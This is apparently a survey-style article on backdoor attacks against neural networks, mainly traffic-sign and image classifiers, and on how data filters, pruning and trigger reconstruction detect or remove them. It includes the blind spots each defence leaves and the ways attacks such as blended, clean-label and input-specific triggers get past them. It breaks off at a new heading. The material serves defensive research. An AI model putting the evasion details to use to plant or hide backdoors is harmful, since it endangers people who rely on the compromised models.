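# Combining backdoor defences: whether several cover more attacks than one

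## What a backdoor is and where a defence can act

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern, word or condition that an attacker has chosen. The model behaves as its owner expects on all other inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that learn from labelled pictures to sort new ones into a fixed set of classes, but attackers can plant backdoors in language models too. Since 2018 researchers have published well over a hundred defences. Some filter the training data, some repair the finished model and some screen its inputs. Each relies on the backdoor leaving a particular kind of trace, so an attack that leaves a different kind can get through. This is the usual argument for combining defences, but experiments are needed to test whether a combination stops more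 attacks than one good defence.

### The stop sign with a yellow square

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes what has become the standard example. A user hands the training of a network to a dishonest outside company. The company copies some of the training photographs of stop signs, places a small yellow square on each copy and labels the copies as speed-limit signs. It then trains the network on both the originals and the copies. The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

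The network in their experiment finds signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Without a backdoor, it reached an average accuracy of 90.0%. The backdoored version reached 89.3% on ordinary photographs and classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. In one test outside the data set, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

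A user who tests the delivered model on photographs held back from training will find nothing wrong, because none of those photographs contains the square. The average accuracy hides a fall from 88.3% to 82.9% on speed-limit signs and a rise on warning signs. To notice these changes, the user would need an honestly trained model for comparison, and a user who already had one would have little need for the company's model.

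The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, here the speed-limit signs. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, so 100 altered pictures in a training set of 10,000 is a rate of 1%. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

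Suppose the user tests the model on 1,000 ordinary photographs and it classifies 893 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 89.3%. Someone who knows the trigger then adds the yellow square to 200 photographs of stop signs. The model classifies 180 of them as speed limits, which makes the attack success rate 90%. The other 20 count as failures for the attacker even if the model classified them as warning signs, so a low attack success rate does not by itself mean that the model classifies triggered signs correctly. The user can't calculate the attack success rate, because that requires knowing the trigger. Researchers can calculate it in experiments where they planted the backdoor themselves.

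### How attacks differ

The yellow square is a patch, a small fixed pattern that replaces the pixels beneath it. If x is the original image, p the pattern and m a mask that equals 1 where the square goes and 0 elsewhere, the poisoned image is (1 − m)·x + m·p, pixel by pixel. Many defences depend on the mask being small, the pattern being the same every time, or both.

A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed a key pattern k, such as a Hello Kitty picture or random noise, into an image x as α·k + (1 − α)·x. The attacker keeps the ratio α low in the training data so that a person is unlikely to notice the pattern, but can raise it during the attack to increase the success rate. They tested the attack on face recognition, with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and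 counted a prediction only when the model gave it a probability above 0.85. With 115 poisoned examples, roughly 0.02% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. With a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 examples raised the success rate above 90%. To stop such an attack, a data filter has to find these few poisoned images among hundreds of thousands.

In an input-specific attack, every image gets its own trigger. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network, a generator, to draw a pattern for each image. During training, they gave about a tenth of the images their own triggers and the target label. Another tenth received triggers drawn for other images and kept their correct labels, so that the classifier learned to ignore triggers made for a different image. They also penalised the generator for drawing similar patterns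 for different images. On a set of German traffic signs, the model had a clean accuracy of 99.27% and an attack success rate of 99.84%, and it still classified 96.80% of images correctly when they carried another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects, it classified only 88.16% correctly in that last test, so some triggers did work on images they were not made for. The attacker must control the training run, because the classifier and the generator learn together.

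All three attacks, as described, put a false label on the poisoned images, so a person checking the data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that avoids this, now usually called a clean-label attack. The attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class. Adding a yellow square to real speed-limit signs would achieve little on its own, because the network can classify them without it. So the attacker also distorts the images enough to make them hard for the network to classify by their content, but not enough to make the label look wrong to a human. This makes the square the easiest feature for the network to learn.

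An attacker who has the model can directly change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. In a crude version of this, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network classified 45.1% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 61.6% without the edit, and 68.3% of clean signs, compared with 74.9%. This edit strengthened a backdoor that poisoned data had already planted, but editing can also plant one from scratch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes BadEdit, a method that rewrites associations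 inside a language model. BadEdit needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its attack success rate is often close to 100%.

These categories overlap because they describe different features of an attack. "Patch" and "blended" describe how the trigger looks, "clean-label" describes the labels, and "weight editing" describes how the backdoor is inserted. A clean-label attack can use a patch, for example. So even if a defence is tested on five attacks, those attacks may have much in common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, found that the vast majority used only attacks with false labels, and that most relied on simple visible patches.

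### Where a defence can act

There are four points at which a defender can step in, and what the defender holds decides which of them are open.

| Point of action | What the defender must hold | What the defender can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples and their labels; for many filters, also a model trained on them | Discard or correct suspicious examples |
| Training process | The data, the weights and control of the training run | Change how the model learns, so that the trigger does not take hold |
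| Finished model | The weights, usually with a small trusted clean sample | Inspect the model, refuse it or repair it |
| Incoming input | A running model, sometimes only its outputs; often a trusted clean sample | Reject a suspicious input or strip out the trigger |

The user in the traffic-sign example has a finished model and some test photographs. The company has the poisoned pictures, so the user can't filter them. Somebody who downloads pictures from the web and trains on them has access to the data, the training run and the weights, but can't be sure that any of the pictures are clean. If an attacker edits the weights directly, a defence can't act at the data stage. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, point out that such an attack may leave no clear mark in the training data and can survive later fine-tuning (further training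 on new data). They call for records of where a model came from and checks that nobody has altered it since.

A defender may not always have a clean sample that can be trusted, although Abad and colleagues describe having one as a standard assumption in the literature. The assumption is mild for traffic signs, since a careful person could photograph and label a few hundred, but much stronger when the only data available come from the same source as the poison. Inspecting those data by eye will not help against a clean-label attack.

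Research has concentrated on the finished model. Nearly 60% of the defences in the same review act there, and 33% act during training. Filters applied before training, and hybrids that combine an earlier stage with a later one, are rare, at less than 5%, and fewer than 1% of the defences cover every stage. Reese and colleagues defend this emphasis on the grounds that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. Abad and colleagues object that a defender who waits for the finished model has already let the attack succeed. Both points are fair, but the emphasis on finished models has left little research on combining defences across stages.

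### Detecting an example, detecting a model, removing a backdoor

Papers on backdoor defence pursue three different ends, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

Detecting a poisoned example means judging whether a single item is poisoned, either a training picture or an input that arrives after deployment. A filter that finds nine in ten of the poisoned pictures in a training set is good at this, but it can still miss enough of them to leave a backdoor. If the attacker in the face-recognition experiment had inserted 570 pictures with sunglasses, the filter would have missed 57, and 57 were enough to plant the backdoor in that experiment.

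Detecting a backdoored model means classifying the whole model as backdoored or clean. This is difficult because a model that is bad at recognising some class can look much like one with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a major problem throughout the TrojAI programme, and that its test team had to train very accurate models so that ordinary errors would not interfere with detection. Even when an alarm is correct, the user has to reject the model and is left without one.

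Removal produces a changed model in place of a verdict. A defender can attempt it without knowing whether a backdoor exists, but the attempt nearly always costs some clean accuracy, and if the model was sound to begin with the defender has paid for nothing. There is also no guarantee that the whole backdoor has gone. The TrojAI evaluators scored removal with a measure they named fidelity, in which ASR stands for attack success rate:

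fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before)

If a repair takes the traffic-sign model from an attack success rate of 90% to 9%, and from a clean accuracy of 90% to 81%, each factor is 0.9 and the fidelity is their product, 0.81. A repair that left clean accuracy unchanged and cut the attack success rate to about 17% would get the same score, but the two outcomes are very different for a car. Reading the attack success rate and clean accuracy separately is safer wherever a paper gives both.

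The terminology is not settled. Reese and colleagues use "mitigation" for both rejecting suspicious inputs and repairing weights. Rejecting an input can block an attack, but it leaves the backdoor in the model, where a trigger that goes undetected can still activate it.

### Chains and ensembles

Defences can work together in a chain or in an ensemble. In a chain, each defence acts on what the previous one left. A defender might filter the training set, train on the remainder, prune the resulting network (remove neurons suspected of carrying the backdoor) and then screen inputs once the model is in use. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering at run time and continuous monitoring, which amounts to a loose chain. Their advice is precautionary and is not based on a trial that compared the combination with its parts.

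An ensemble runs several detectors in parallel on the same model or input and combines their results into one decision. It might flag the model or input if any detector does, or only if most do, or it might average their scores.

Chains and ensembles fail in different ways. Each step in a chain changes what the next step works on. For example, a filter that removes most of the poisoned pictures also changes the backdoor that the pruning step must find, so results for the two steps taken separately may not predict how well they work together. Each detector in an ensemble gives the same verdict it would give alone, and the gain depends on whether the detectors miss different attacks and on how many false alarms the merging rule allows. An ensemble of detectors only produces a verdict, and if the defender responds to an alarm by repairing the model, the ensemble becomes the first step of a chain.

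## How the main defences work and what each one assumes

Whether two defences miss different attacks depends on the trace each one detects. Activation clustering and spectral signatures filter the training data, pruning repairs a finished model, and trigger reconstruction inspects one. All four are early methods that researchers still use. Abad and colleagues found that fine-pruning, which combines pruning with further training, is one of the three defences that papers most often choose for comparison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process code.

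Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, in which each number is the activation of one neuron. In an image classifier, early layers respond to edges and other small details, and late layers respond to larger features such as the outline of a sign. The list that a late layer produces for an image is the network's representation of that image, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in that layer.

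### Activation clustering

A backdoored network can assign two pictures to the same class for different reasons. It recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of such signs, and it assigns a poisoned stop sign to that class because it finds the features of a stop sign together with a yellow square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to show in the activations. (The Chen and colleagues who attacked face recognition are a different group.) Their method has seven steps:

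1. Train a network on the whole suspect data set.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Sort these records by class.
4. Within each class, shrink each record to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent components. In a space with thousands of dimensions, near and far points become hard to tell apart by distance.
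5. Split each class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every example to the nearer one, moving the centres until the assignment settles.
6. Judge whether either group is poison.
7. Delete the poison and retrain from scratch, or give the poisoned examples their correct labels and continue training.

Step 5 always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so detecting poison depends on step 6. The test that takes the least computation compares the sizes of the groups. If 15% of a class is poison, the split should be about 15 to 85. The clean classes in these experiments split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 30 to 70. The defender has to assume an upper limit on the share of poison, and a limit above 30% would have flagged clean classes in these experiments.

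Another test uses the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is high when the groups are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

The most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, requires more training. The defender removes a suspect group, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the group as poisoned if l/p is below 1, because a network that was not trained on the poisoned stop signs will mostly classify them as stop signs rather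 than as their given label. Poisoned groups scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean groups between 3.5 and 316.

The three tests can disagree. In one experiment, poisoned stop and speed-limit signs made up 30% of the warning-sign class. The class split 29 to 71, close to the most uneven split of a clean class, and its silhouette score was 0.09 with and without the poison. The reclassification score was 0 for the poisoned version and 5.83 for the clean one, so only reclassification separated them clearly.

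On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method correctly identified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6% accuracy, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method did equally well on traffic signs and film reviews. Continuing to train an MNIST model after relabelling the poisoned examples took 14 passes over those examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full data set. Unlike most defences, the method needs no trusted clean data.

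All of this assumes that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network. Chen and colleagues give a plausible reason for this. A network must distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs to classify either, so a poisoned stop sign still produces activations typical of stop signs. Classification does not similarly require the network to separate different kinds of speed-limit sign. In one test they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned examples had activations close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the activations of the three merged digits stayed much closer together. This reasoning is weaker for a clean-label attack, where the poisoned speed-limit signs really are speed-limit signs.

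The poisoned group must also be large enough. K-means searches for the split that most reduces the total squared distance from examples to their cluster centres. Splitting five thousand clean examples in half can reduce that total more than isolating five poisoned ones, unless those five lie very far from the rest. Chen and colleagues did not test poisoned shares below 10% of a class, partly because their traffic-sign attack did not work at that level.

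The poisoned share of the target class matters more here than the poisoning rate over the whole data set. In the face-recognition attack with sunglasses, the 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the training data. But if the 600,000 images were spread evenly over 1,283 people, each person had about 470, and the 57 images were roughly 11% of the target's class. In a class of 5,000, they would be about 1%. An attack with a tiny poisoning rate can therefore still leave a visible group when classes are small.

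### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use the representations. They look for the direction in which each class varies most and remove the examples furthest out along it, without dividing the class into groups.

The defender again trains a network on the suspect data and collects the representations of each class from a late layer. Write R(x) for the representation of example x and R̄ for the average over the class. Subtracting R̄ from every R(x) centres the class on zero. The centred vectors form the rows of a matrix, and the top right singular vector of that matrix, v, is the direction of length 1 along which they spread out most. Each example gets the score

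score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the class average along v. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added by the defender's estimate, and retrains from scratch.

Suppose a class has four clean examples and one poisoned one, and the layer has only two neurons. The average of the five representations is (0.6, 0.8), and the direction of greatest spread happens to be v = (0.6, 0.8) too.

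| Example | Representation | After subtracting the average | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Clean B | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Clean C | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Clean D | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −1.8) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Poisoned | (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.0 | 16.00 |

The scores add up to 22, while the same sum along the direction at right angles to v is only 2. The poison creates most of the spread, so v points towards it. A defender who expects at most one poisoned example would remove the 1.5 highest-scoring examples. Rounding down to 1 removes only the poisoned example, and rounding up to 2 also removes clean example D.

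Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, ε the poisoned share of the class, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. If this is large compared with σ², then v points roughly along that line. It is enough that

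Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

In the example Δ² is 25, σ² is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the condition requires Δ² to be at least 15, and the class meets it. If only one example in a hundred were poisoned and the distances stayed the same, the condition would require 300. To meet the condition, the poison must lie about 8σ from the clean average when it makes up 10% of the class, about 24σ at 1% and about 77σ at 0.1%. The filter may work at shorter distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. But the required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks, so an attack with very few poisoned examples is hard for this filter too.

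They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, using a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. With 500 poisoned images, the filter never missed more than 7 in the main set of tests. With 250, it usually missed few or none, but it missed 57 in the worst case, where the poisoned images were planes with one grey pixel, labelled "bird".

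Even then, retraining reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same number of sunglasses pictures was enough to plant a backdoor in the face-recognition experiment, so the number of poisoned examples left does not by itself show whether a filter has worked. This attack was also weak from the start, since its 74.2% success rate was below the level of about 90% at which Tran and colleagues counted a backdoor as successfully planted.

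The filter removes the same number of examples from every class and does not determine whether a class contains poison. In a CIFAR-10 test with 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

The main direction of variation can also miss the poison altogether. If the poisoned example stays at (3, 4) but the four clean ones move to (8, −6), (−8, 6), (4, −3) and (−4, 3), the clean examples spread widely along a line at right angles to the poison, and v follows that line. The clean examples score 100, 100, 25 and 25, and the poisoned one scores 0. The filter therefore removes a clean example, which raises the poisoned share from one in five to one in four. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a general case of this kind, in which filtering can only increase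 the share of poison.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses both weaknesses. It estimates the spread of the clean data with statistics that a few outliers cannot distort much, then rescales the representations so that the clean data vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poison stand out more. An ordinary estimate would include the spread that the poison causes, so rescaling by it would hide the poison again. Hayase and colleagues report that their filter removes the backdoor completely in every case where the benchmark attacks succeed, including cases with too little poison for earlier filters to work.

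### When poisoned examples do not stand apart

Activation clustering and spectral signatures use different mathematics but rely on the same assumption, which *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) calls latent separability. Both assume that, inside the backdoored network, the poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters, while the examples of any other class form only one. Running both filters may correct some errors that either makes alone, for instance where a clean class varies widely in one direction. It offers little protection against poison whose representations mix with the clean ones, because neither filter then has a separation to find.

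The size of the trigger does not reliably predict whether the representations of poisoned and clean images will separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that they do not separate well for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues also left the most poisoned images behind with single-pixel triggers, but only when they had added 250 poisoned images. When they added 500, 7 remained for one of the same two triggers and none for the other. A small trigger therefore seems to weaken the separation without preventing it, and adding more poisoned images can offset this effect.

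Attackers can make the separation much smaller. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of its poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, even though the filter was given the class to search.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives a different kind of counterexample. It computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained triggered ones, and the scores overlapped heavily. Many clean sets scored in the highest range, so a threshold would have flagged them before some of the sets with triggered images. As the title indicates, the triggers exploited weaknesses that arise in ordinary training. No poisoned data had taught these networks to link a trigger to a false label, so there was less reason to expect triggered images to form a separate cluster. The result reveals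 little about planted backdoors, but it shows that a low silhouette score is not evidence that a model has no usable trigger.

### Pruning neurons that clean inputs barely use

A defender who receives a finished model has no poisoned examples to cluster. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) instead starts from the observation that a network must have had spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues had already found neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. If the backdoor depends on such neurons, a defender can find them without knowing the trigger by looking for neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

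The defender runs a trusted clean sample through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is a channel, a small filter that the network slides across the whole image. The defender removes the channel with the lowest average, measures clean accuracy, and repeats this with the next lowest until accuracy falls to a preset limit. The procedure requires no training, only running the model on the sample.

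Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The defender first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. The defender then removes channels that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts to remove channels that are necessary for clean accuracy, and stops when accuracy drops.

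Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks and allowed clean accuracy to fall by about 4%. For a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0%. For a network that recognises spoken digits, with a noise pattern as the trigger, the rate fell from 77% to 13%. For a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note as the trigger, it fell from 98% to 35%. The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the attacker wanted any wrong answer and success was measured as the relative loss of accuracy on triggered signs. A mistake caused by pruning on such a sign would therefore be counted as a successful attack.

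The attack success rate dropped sharply only after the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the channels in the layer. They could see this because they had planted the backdoors, but a defender can't and has only the accuracy limit to go by. If clean accuracy starts to fall before the backdoor channels are removed, the defender stops too early. Wang, Yao and colleagues report in *Neural Cleanse* that fine-pruning rapidly reduced the performance of one of their own networks, which classified German traffic signs.

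Pruning assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that clean inputs barely activate. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can break this assumption by spreading the backdoor over active neurons. The trigger might make an active neuron fire much more strongly than usual, or suppress neurons that clean images activate. Ranking neurons by their average activation on clean data doesn't reveal either effect. Pruning then removes useful neurons first, and clean accuracy falls while the backdoor still works.

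### Trigger reconstruction

Wang and colleagues search for the trigger. In a model with a patch-trigger backdoor, the same small change moves an image of any other class into the target class. In a clean model, a change that does this for nearly all images has to be larger, because it must override what the images show. The defender can therefore look for a class that images can be moved into with an unusually small change.

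For each class t, the method takes the formula for a patch trigger, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, and treats the mask m and the pattern p as unknowns. The mask can now take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. This lets the defender adjust m and p in small steps, using the same kind of optimisation that trains networks, to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and the loss is high when that prediction is not t. The term |m| is the sum of all mask values and measures the size of the change. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the change still moves more than 99% of the images into class t.

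The defender now has one mask size for each class and checks whether any is abnormally small. The check uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. A class's anomaly index is its mask size's distance from the median, divided by 1.4826 times this deviation. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

A model with seven classes might have mask sizes of 12, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 110. The median is 85. The distances from it are 73, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 25, and their median is 10. The class with the mask of 12 has an index of 73 / 14.8, or about 4.9, so the defender flags it. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the smallest mask had been 60, the index would be 25 / 14.8, or about 1.7, and the model would pass.

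Wang and colleagues ran the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The models recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and the triggers covered about 1% to 7% of the image. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. In the backdoored models, the method sometimes also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 people in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

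When the attacker had poisoned the training data with a white square, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place and was often nearly the right size. For the traffic signs, the mask size was 14.7, compared with a true size of 16. Two other models had a backdoor from the Trojan attack, which designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. In these models, the reconstructed triggers were only about 9% and 16% of the original size and appeared elsewhere in the image. They still worked as triggers, so the alarm was correct even though they differed from the attacker's.

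This matters if the defender uses the reconstruction to guide a repair. Wang and colleagues pruned the 30% of neurons in one layer of a Trojan model that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the model with the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had almost fully worked.

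The method assumes that one fixed change works on images from all classes, that this change is small, and that only a few classes are targets. Larger triggers make the target class look more like the others. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the index fell below the threshold once the square trigger exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. This limit depends on how large a change the clean classes need, and was 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 people.

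A trigger that covers the whole image could get past this check. A blended trigger fits the same formula, with a mask that equals the blending ratio α at every pixel. At α = 0.2 on a 32-by-32 image, the mask adds up to about 205, slightly more than the 196 of a 14-by-14 square. The check may still detect such a trigger if the search finds a smaller change that also activates the backdoor. Wang and colleagues used solid white squares to test larger triggers, so those results don't show whether the check detects blended ones.

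Other attacks violate the remaining parts of the assumption. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, small masks were no longer unusual, so the outlier test became unreliable, although the search still reconstructed the triggers correctly. If a trigger works only on images from one class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes instead of every target. The search also looks for a single pattern that works on all images, but Nguyen and Tran used input-specific triggers and trained their model to ignore a pattern made for another image.

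### Where the assumptions overlap

The assumptions behind pruning and the two data filters overlap. If a neuron is quiet on clean images and fires on triggered ones, the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in that neuron's activation. A backdoor that pruning can remove is therefore likely to leave some separation for a filter to find, though the filter may use a different layer. But pruning may not remove a backdoor that a filter can detect, because poisoned examples can also differ through an unusual pattern of activity in neurons that clean images use. An attacker who makes the representations of poisoned and clean examples nearly identical is likely to get past both filters and pruning.

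Trigger reconstruction depends on how large a change the input needs, not on whether the representations of poisoned inputs separate from clean ones. A small patch can remain a shortcut even when its representations mix with clean ones, and a blended trigger that is too large to reconstruct may still produce a distinct cluster. In principle, then, a data filter and trigger reconstruction complement each other better than two data filters do. However, the defender needs both the training data for the filter and trusted clean images for reconstruction.

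Abbasi and colleagues recommend classifying defences by the same features as attacks, because this shows which attacks lack a defence. The table classifies these four methods that way.

| Defence | Required access | Trace sought | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training data with labels, and a model trained on them; no trusted clean data | Two distinct groups of activations within one class | Very few poisoned examples in a class; poisoned representations that mix with clean ones |
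| Spectral signatures | Training data with labels, a model trained on them, and an upper limit on the amount of poison | Examples far out along the class's main direction of variation | Very few poisoned examples in a class; mixed representations; clean variation that outweighs the poison |
| Pruning | The model's weights and a trusted clean sample | Neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs | Backdoors spread over neurons that clean inputs also activate |
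| Trigger reconstruction | The model's weights and a trusted clean sample | A class that one small, fixed change can reach from all others | Triggers that cover much or all of the image; input-specific triggers; many target classes; triggers that work on only some classes |

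## How many attacks one defence covers, and what a second can add

The number of attacks a defence stops in practice can change a great deal with the rule for when an attack counts as stopped. A list of blind spots does not give this number.

### Defining coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated set of attacks that a defence stops at a stated threshold. For a defence that cleans the training data or repairs the model, the threshold has two parts, a ceiling on the attack success rate that remains and a limit on the clean accuracy lost. Take n attacks that all work on an undefended model. Let s be the attack success rate after the defence and d the fall in clean accuracy, in percentage points. With a ceiling S and a limit D,

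coverage(S, D) = (number of attacks with s ≤ S and d ≤ D) / n

A detector meets the threshold if it flags at least a set share of triggered inputs or backdoored models and its false alarm rate, the share of clean ones it wrongly flags, does not exceed a set maximum.

In *TROJANZOO*, a testing platform from 2020, Pang, Zhang and colleagues ran fine-pruning against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Afterwards, three attacks had success rates between 59% and 73%, four had rates between 10.4% and 13.4%, and one had a rate of 0%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. If an attack counts as covered when its success rate is 15% or lower, fine-pruning covers five of the eight. With a limit of 10% it covers only one, but that limit is too strict here because a model guessing at random among ten classes would put about 10% of triggered images in the target class.

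The limit on lost accuracy matters as much. Adversarial retraining, which trains the model further on images altered to mislead it, kept all eight attacks at or below 10.5% but lowered clean accuracy by between 10.4 and 11.4 points. At the 15% ceiling, it therefore covers all eight attacks if the defender accepts a loss of 12 points, but none if the limit is 5.

An attack that fails without any defence should not count towards the number of attacks a defence covers. Abad and colleagues tested five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). Three of the attacks were BadNets, the blended attack and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The others were AdvDoor, whose trigger is a pattern computed to mislead the network on many different images, and Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On undefended MNIST models, AdvDoor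 succeeded less than 6% of the time and Narcissus less than 0.2%. On undefended ImageNet-1K models, both succeeded less than 2% of the time. If these two attacks counted, a defence that did nothing would get credit for stopping two out of five, so only the other three should count on MNIST and ImageNet-1K.

### How far single defences reach

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested 16 defences against 12 attacks, using four image data sets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They evaluated 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. The total is the same in the journal version, published in August 2025.

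Most defences removed BadNets easily. On all four data sets, however, most defences failed against the blended attack, which dates from the same year. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the two CIFAR sets and the German traffic signs. A test against BadNets on CIFAR-10 is therefore close to a best case for the defence.

The poisoning rate has a less regular effect. After activation clustering or spectral signatures, the attack success rate mostly rose with the poisoning rate, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of poisoned examples that these defences miss. The undefended attacks also grew stronger as the rate rose, so this result is consistent with the expectation that small amounts of poison are harder to find. Against fine-pruning and other methods that retrain the model on a small clean sample, the attack success rate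 first rose and then fell sharply. In one case they examined, a label-consistent attack, the model poisoned at 5% classified 99% of the clean sample correctly before retraining, so further training changed little. At 10% it classified 92% correctly, and training on the sample changed the network much more.

Anti-backdoor learning sets aside the examples a network learns fastest and then trains the network to forget them. Against the same attack, none of the 500 examples it set aside were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%. Each entry in the set of attacks therefore has to specify the poisoning rate as well as the type of attack, or the same defence can both cover an attack and miss it.

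Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, and none of the defences did well on all three data sets. Two defences, NAD and PDB, were strong on MNIST. NAD retrains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, and PDB plants the defender's own backdoor to override the attacker's. On CIFAR-100, both cut the attack success rate to 1% or less for simple added patterns and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%, but the Narcissus attack was much harder to stop. On ImageNet-1K, NAD left a clean accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing, and PDB did not finish within ten hours.

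The only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K was Metasift, which selects a part of the training data that it identifies as clean. It kept the success rate of all three working attacks at 0.7% or less, with a clean accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, it left a clean accuracy of roughly 12%, while every undefended model averaged above 50%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they think probably made several defences look worse than they could be.

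These differences between data sets are a reason to choose a defence carefully, but not by themselves a reason to combine several, because a defender knows which data set the model will use and can test defences on it beforehand. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so a combination is useful if its members fail on different attacks within the same setting.

### What an average hides

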